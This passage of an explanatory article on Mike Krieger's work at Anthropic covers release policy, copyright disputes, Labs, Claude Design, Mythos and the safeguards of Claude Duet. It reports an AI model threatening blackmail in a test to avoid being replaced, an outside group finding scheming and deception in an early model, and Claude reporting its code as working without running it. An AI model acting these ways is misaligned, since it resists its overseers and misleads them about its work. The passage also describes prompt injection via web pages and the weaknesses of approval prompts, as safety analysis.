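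The company therefore did roughly what Krieger said it does. But on May 14, eight days before the release, it changed the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with unusual access. Defending against them is extremely difficult, and there may have been good reasons for the change. Still, a policy that ties releases to safeguards constrains the company less if it can narrow those safeguards shortly before a release.

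In the most widely reported test, Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read e-mails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of trials in which the replacement was said to share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it almost no choice except blackmail or acceptance, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists such behavior among the safety risks of retiring models.

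Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and said it had largely fixed the problems.

The policy's thresholds covered weapons and the automation of AI research. They did not include blackmail or deception, so the policy alone could not have stopped the release over these results. Anthropic's staff had to judge whether the results were serious enough to stop it, and concluded that they were not. The policy gives the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, not to Krieger. The release supports Krieger's claim that the checks happen, but it gives less evidence of how much they slow Anthropic down, since it is hard to tell from outside whether the ASL-3 work delayed Opus 4.

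### Crawling and copyright

Much of the 2024 Decoder interview was about the data Anthropic used to train Claude. The host, Nilay Patel, said that many creative people saw AI as a theft of their work. Krieger said that most of the training data came from web pages copied by a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, and that Anthropic licensed some other sources. He said the crawler obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Patel asked whether it had done so before people started complaining. Krieger said it had, and that Anthropic had corrected cases where the crawler did not pick up the file properly.

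The repair site iFixit had complained that July of nearly a million visits from Anthropic's crawler in a day. iFixit's terms of use banned AI training, but its robots.txt did not yet block the crawler, and the visits stopped once it did. Krieger's answer could therefore be true without resolving the objection, because every website would still have to opt out. Reddit went further in a June 2025 lawsuit, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

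Patel also asked about a group of authors who had sued Anthropic in August 2024 for training Claude on their books, and whether a product could become so useful that people would accept the trade. Krieger said it depended on the use. He thought a chatbot that tries to do everything threatens everyone, but people can see the value of a tool with a specific purpose, such as helping a programmer. He added that Anthropic tried to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text, and that the company's decision not to generate images, music or video had helped persuade him to join.

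More pointedly, Patel said that Anthropic charged $20 a month while the people whose work it had used got nothing. Krieger called the connection to real people interesting and said he would like to spend more time on it, but he did not propose a way to pay them.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which he ruled was not fair use. Anthropic settled in September for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month.

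Anthropic therefore paid the authors for the piracy, not for the training Patel had asked about. The ruling also makes Krieger's description of the data look incomplete, since he had mentioned web crawling and licensed sources but not pirated books. Anthropic downloaded the books before he joined, and he may not have known about them.

### Companies that bought AI without measuring it

By late 2025 Krieger was talking more about whether customers got anything for their money. Two years earlier, he said, many companies had bought AI without deciding what success would look like. In *Instagram cofounder rips ‘AI FOMO’ that caused a rush to adopt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he blamed fear of missing out among the executives who buy technology. At the Decagon event he also blamed the sellers, who had promised that some early products would automate all of a person's work at the press of a button.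 He said people tried those products once and gave up.

He advised companies to start with one ambitious but limited task and test whether AI did it well before adding others. For Claude Code, he suggested a simpler measure, the number of engineers who use it every day, because people don't keep using a tool that doesn't help them.

That is weaker than it sounds. The research group METR found in July 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were from early 2025, and later ones are much better, but the study shows that people can willingly use something that slows them down. A few months earlier, Krieger had told Rachitsky that Claude should be judged by whether it helped people get their work done, not by engagement, though he acknowledged that this is harder to measure. His example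 was a prototype that he built with Claude in about 25 minutes and guessed would otherwise have taken six hours.

### A larger organization and a new CTO

In October 2025 Anthropic hired Rahul Patil, previously CTO of the payments company Stripe, as its CTO. Patil took over inference (running trained models for users) and engineering across product, computing infrastructure, data science and security. His predecessor, co-founder Sam McCandlish, became chief architect and focused on training large models.

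When Krieger was appointed, his job included product engineering. After Patil arrived, Krieger was formally left with product management, design, and deciding what the engineers should build. The product organization had meanwhile grown from about 30 people to several hundred, though he had hoped to avoid even doubling it. By then he had told Daniela Amodei that he wanted to leave and start another company.

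## Anthropic Labs since January 2026

On January 13, 2026, Anthropic announced that Krieger was leaving the CPO post to join Anthropic Labs, where he would build products with company co-founder Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the product organization, working closely with Patil, the CTO. In Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, Daniela Amodei said that AI was advancing so fast that the company had to change how it built and organized. She wanted one group to discover new products and another to turn the successful ones into something businesses could rely on.

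Krieger's own reasons were more personal. In autumn 2025 he told Daniela Amodei that he wanted to leave. By then, he told Sources in May, running such a large organization had taken him out of what his coach calls his "zone of competence." He gave another reason in a mid-2026 onstage interview, written up in AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026). As CPO he had used Claude for tasks such as criticizing his strategy documents, while other people were building things with it. He was building on weekends too, and decided he had to change jobs. Labs offered him much of what he would have wanted from a startup, without his having to found one.

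His exact position is a little unclear. He was introduced at the conference as a member of technical staff, and he said he had moved into an individual contributor role, which normally means managing nobody. But Sources reported that he runs Labs, and the conference host said he was leading it. Both descriptions may be right, because people who lead projects at Labs usually don't manage the others working on them.

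### Two-week reviews

Krieger describes Labs' mission as finding the next Claude Code. Most of the team's members are former founders. He told Every that Labs starts a project only if someone has extreme conviction about the problem, though not necessarily about the solution. Labs had closed some projects and realized afterwards that nobody working on them had really believed in the idea.

The person with the conviction is often a designer or an engineer with a strong interest in the product. At the time of the Every interview, Labs had only one product manager. On some projects, the designer who had the idea builds quickly, and a software engineer follows to make sure the result works. Krieger compares the two to co-founders.

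Every two weeks, Labs reviews each project and decides whether to continue it, change its direction or close it. Krieger said that Labs had closed projects in essentially every cycle. People from a closed project return to a common pool and join other projects, but they keep the same engineering manager, who looks after their development, so that Labs doesn't have to reorganize every two weeks. Krieger began one meeting about a closure by saying that he was sad and frustrated and wished the project had worked, which made it easier for others to say the same.

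He also tries to keep teams small for longer than seems natural. He said that while one person can still hold the whole idea in their head, extra people slow the work down because they spend their time coordinating. He had seen this at Artifact, where the whole team would join a video call to discuss what to do next, although he and Systrom wanted to argue it out in a room.

Two weeks is a short time to judge some products. Artifact would have been close to its worst at a two-week review, though Krieger might have been glad to learn sooner that it would fail. The method is also hard to judge from outside, because the public mostly sees the projects that survived.

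### Early releases and rewrites

Cowork, an agent that brings Claude Code's abilities to office work, is the best-known example of an early release. Anthropic released it as a research preview the day before announcing Krieger's move. The company had been considering such a product for a long time, and once it decided to go ahead, it built the first version in ten days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Labs team gets a shake-up* credits Labs with the work. Krieger said that this version lacked a hundred things it could have had, but that another two months and 50 more features might not have made it more useful. The ten days don't include the earlier thinking or the work on Claude Code, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to build a new product from scratch.

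Krieger rebuilt Burbn with Claude in two hours. Claude reproduced all the app's features and added photo filters, which Burbn never had. Krieger suspects Claude knew what the app had later become. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude could have found the idea for Instagram, since that idea was probably in its training data. Krieger also finds that models are good at adding features but not at deciding what to cut.

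Labs made the same mistake with a recent product. Each option took so little work to add that the team kept adding more, and by the time early users were due to try the product, the combinations were hard to test and even to explain.

One remedy is to start again. Krieger still sees some truth in the warning about second-system syndrome, but a rewrite now takes days, and Claude can check whether the new version is missing anything from the old one. Several times, Labs has built a complete product, found it too complicated or based on a wrong assumption, and thrown it away before launch.

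His most ambitious rewrite was converting a Labs project of a couple hundred thousand lines of code from Python to TypeScript to make it easier to deploy. Claude spent a weekend converting the code and repeatedly comparing the two versions, and Krieger came back on Monday to a finished conversion. AI Engineer points out that he gave no test coverage or measurements from real use. So although the story is good evidence that Claude can finish a job of this size, it is weaker evidence that the new program did everything the old one had done.

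Removing features that customers already use is harder. Krieger told Every that Anthropic had considered dropping Styles, a little-used setting for how Claude writes, but found that a few companies depended on it. At one of them, the chief executive had written a house style for every employee. Anthropic had removed the setting by the time of the AI Engineer interview.

He also wanted to remove the divisions between Claude's chat app, Cowork and Claude Code, which he called "a broken abstraction we need to fix". A user could work out in Cowork exactly what to build, and then have to ask it for a paragraph to paste into Claude Code. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Anthropic combined chat with Cowork in September.

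### Making Claude prove that its code works

Before Claude submits a change, Krieger tells it to prove to itself and then to him that the feature works. Without that instruction, he said, Claude tends to read through the code and report that it looks good. He doesn't accept this, because Claude wrote the code, so his team has to give it a practical way to run the program and see what happens.

In one test, Claude operated a work-journal app that Krieger was building and began talking to the copy of Claude inside it. The first Claude complained about a harsh boss, and the second sympathized. Krieger said nobody would have written an ordinary software test for this. When an app's behavior is partly unpredictable, letting another model use it freely can reveal problems its designers didn't think to look for.

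Running the code is a much better check than rereading it, but Claude is still checking its own work. If it misunderstands what a feature is for, it may well build the wrong thing and then test for the wrong thing. Krieger's questions to his engineers help with this. When he asks why a change works one way and not another, the answer is often that the model picked something without anyone deciding. One engineer told Krieger he had studied Claude's work in advance because he knew the questions were coming.

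For important changes, the team uses documents made with Claude Code that explain the purpose and tradeoffs. Krieger doesn't read every line of code. He has Claude investigate the questions he would ask about it, and he also wants measurements from real use. Changes to a page's appearance get a lighter check because they are easy to fix later. In 2025 he worried about software that neither people nor Claude could maintain. This process should make that less likely, though a reviewer who relies on Claude to explain Claude's code will miss whatever the explanation leaves out.

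### Figma and Claude Design

Krieger joined the board of Figma in July 2025, while he was still CPO. Figma makes software for designing websites and apps, and had worked closely with Anthropic to build Claude into its products. He resigned from the board on April 14, 2026. Mishra (2026) reported in *Anthropic CPO exits Figma board as AI firm enters design space* that Anthropic launched Claude Design on April 17. This Labs product makes designs and working mockups from a conversation with Claude.

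Several reports got his job or the order of events wrong. TechCrunch, in *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board* (2026), still called him chief product officer three months after Vora had taken over. Some reports said he left the board after Claude Design launched, but he had left three days before the launch. According to TechCrunch, Figma disclosed the resignation the same day The Information reported that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product.

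A director owes loyalty to the company and sees its confidential plans. Krieger kept his seat on Figma's board while working in the team that was preparing a possible competitor, so he had a clear conflict of interest by the time he left. Its length depends on when work on Claude Design began and whether he attended Figma's board meetings after that. Given how fast Labs builds, it may have lasted only weeks. Even a longer overlap would be far from proof that he misused anything he had learned.

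Boardroom Alpha summarizes Figma's filing with the US securities regulator as an immediate resignation with no disagreement with the company. This does not rule out a conflict of interest, because a director can have one without disagreeing with anyone, and resigning is a normal way to end it.

In the Sources interview, Krieger's reply was mostly about competition. He said Anthropic releases its own products when they "say something new". He described Claude Design as a product for people like him who aren't designers, and said Figma was better suited to polished production work and collaboration. He added that it "would be a tragedy" if Anthropic had the only product in any field.

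This distinction was reasonable at launch but may not last. Claude Design gained users, and Anthropic released a large update in June and hired a permanent team for it. In the AI Engineer interview, Krieger said he wanted designs to move smoothly between Claude Design and Claude Code, and to become shareable applications that could store data. Those changes would bring the product closer to the professional work he had left to Figma.

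Investors seem to have worried more about Claude Design than about the resignation. Figma's shares rose 5 percent after the disclosure, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026), but Sources described a sharp fall around the product's launch.

### Mythos and the cost of waiting

In the same interview, Krieger discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

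Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains the restriction. The risk from an agent depends on how likely it is to fail and on how much damage a failure could do, which the company calls the "blast radius". Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but each more capable model could do more damage. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could do too much damage for an April release. It expected to release similar models more widely once safeguards had improved and defenders had strengthened important systems.

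Krieger rejected the idea that Anthropic was deliberately holding Mythos back for safety reasons. He said people inside the company believed they should be able to release a model of this class safely, and "the fact that we haven't yet is bad". He seems to have meant that the company should have been able to build good enough safeguards by then. Anthropic made a similar point later that month, writing that the downside of not deploying capable agents was growing.

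Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public about a month after Krieger's remark. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced that Fable 5 would be generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release fits what Krieger had said, since Anthropic added protections and accepted that some users would get worse answers.

Those protections did not end the problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published in September, reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models over the previous few months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some attackers had stolen business customers' login details, which is hard to detect without monitoring how those customers use the model. But many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data, so Anthropic proposed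 storing the data needed for monitoring in cloud systems that the customers control. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without Anthropic retaining their data. This was good for privacy but probably made misuse of those accounts harder to detect.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decisions he announced that day.

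The pause is compatible with Krieger's remark, because he had said only that Anthropic should be able to release such a model safely, and the company now thought its filters were not good enough for the next ones. But it suggests that the June release had not settled the matter. Each more capable model can do more damage if a filter fails, so safeguards that were adequate for Fable 5 may be inadequate for its successors. Even if delay is a failure, as Krieger said, Anthropic had decided by November that releasing the next models with inadequate filters would be a worse one.

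### Claude Duet

Early in 2026, Krieger told Every that the most important product question until the end of August would probably be what could exist between OpenClaw, at one extreme, and most other AI products. OpenClaw is an agent that gives a model many tools and lets it act freely, sometimes in ways its owner didn't intend. Most other products asked permission before using tools, for good reasons, but could do much less. Krieger thought a company could give an agent wide freedom with many safeguards, or find a narrower boundary that still left it useful.

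Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened as a research preview on October 21, combines the two approaches. Duet checks a person's e-mail, calendar and other connected apps every few hours, sends a summary each morning, and works on tasks while the person is away. US subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans could join a waiting list. Meta had launched a similar assistant, Muse, in September, and more than 10 million people had set one up in about six weeks. OpenAI had released its own, Dots, later in September.

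Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, described the limits on what Duet may do.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sending a potentially sensitive message or deleting information | The user must approve |
| Making a payment or creating an account | The user must approve every time |
| Sharing private information, such as health or financial details | The user must explicitly consent; an instruction to send it can count |
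| Sharing passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers | Not allowed, even if the user asks |
| Entering someone else's account, trading securities or moving money between bank accounts | Not allowed, even with approval |

When Duet needs approval, the user sees a card showing the action, the content and the recipient. A separate automated check tests whether the action matches what the user wanted. It runs outside the model doing the task, so instructions hidden in a web page cannot get the model to approve its own action. Duet never receives the user's passwords. The user types them into an encrypted form, and a browser in the cloud enters them on the website.

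Approval is probably the weakest of these protections. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of its permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but someone used to tapping "yes" may also approve a bad payment. The company acknowledges this problem with Duet and says it will keep adjusting how often the app asks. The outright bans matter more because they still apply when the user isn't paying attention.

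Duet also has to decide when to interrupt the user, and too many messages would defeat its purpose. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that it designed the app around the judgment of its model Claude Opus 5.5, which decides what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that the preview can still misread an e-mail thread or get the urgency of a task wrong.

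It is unclear whether Labs built Duet or what part Krieger played in it. Dotson names Karan Ahuja as the leader of the Duet team and doesn't mention Labs. Duet could still have started at Labs, since Claude Design also began there and later got its own team. Duet's handling of passwords is more likely to be connected to Krieger. It follows the design of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for businesses that run their own agents, and that service drew on a Labs project he had led on agents that work for long periods.
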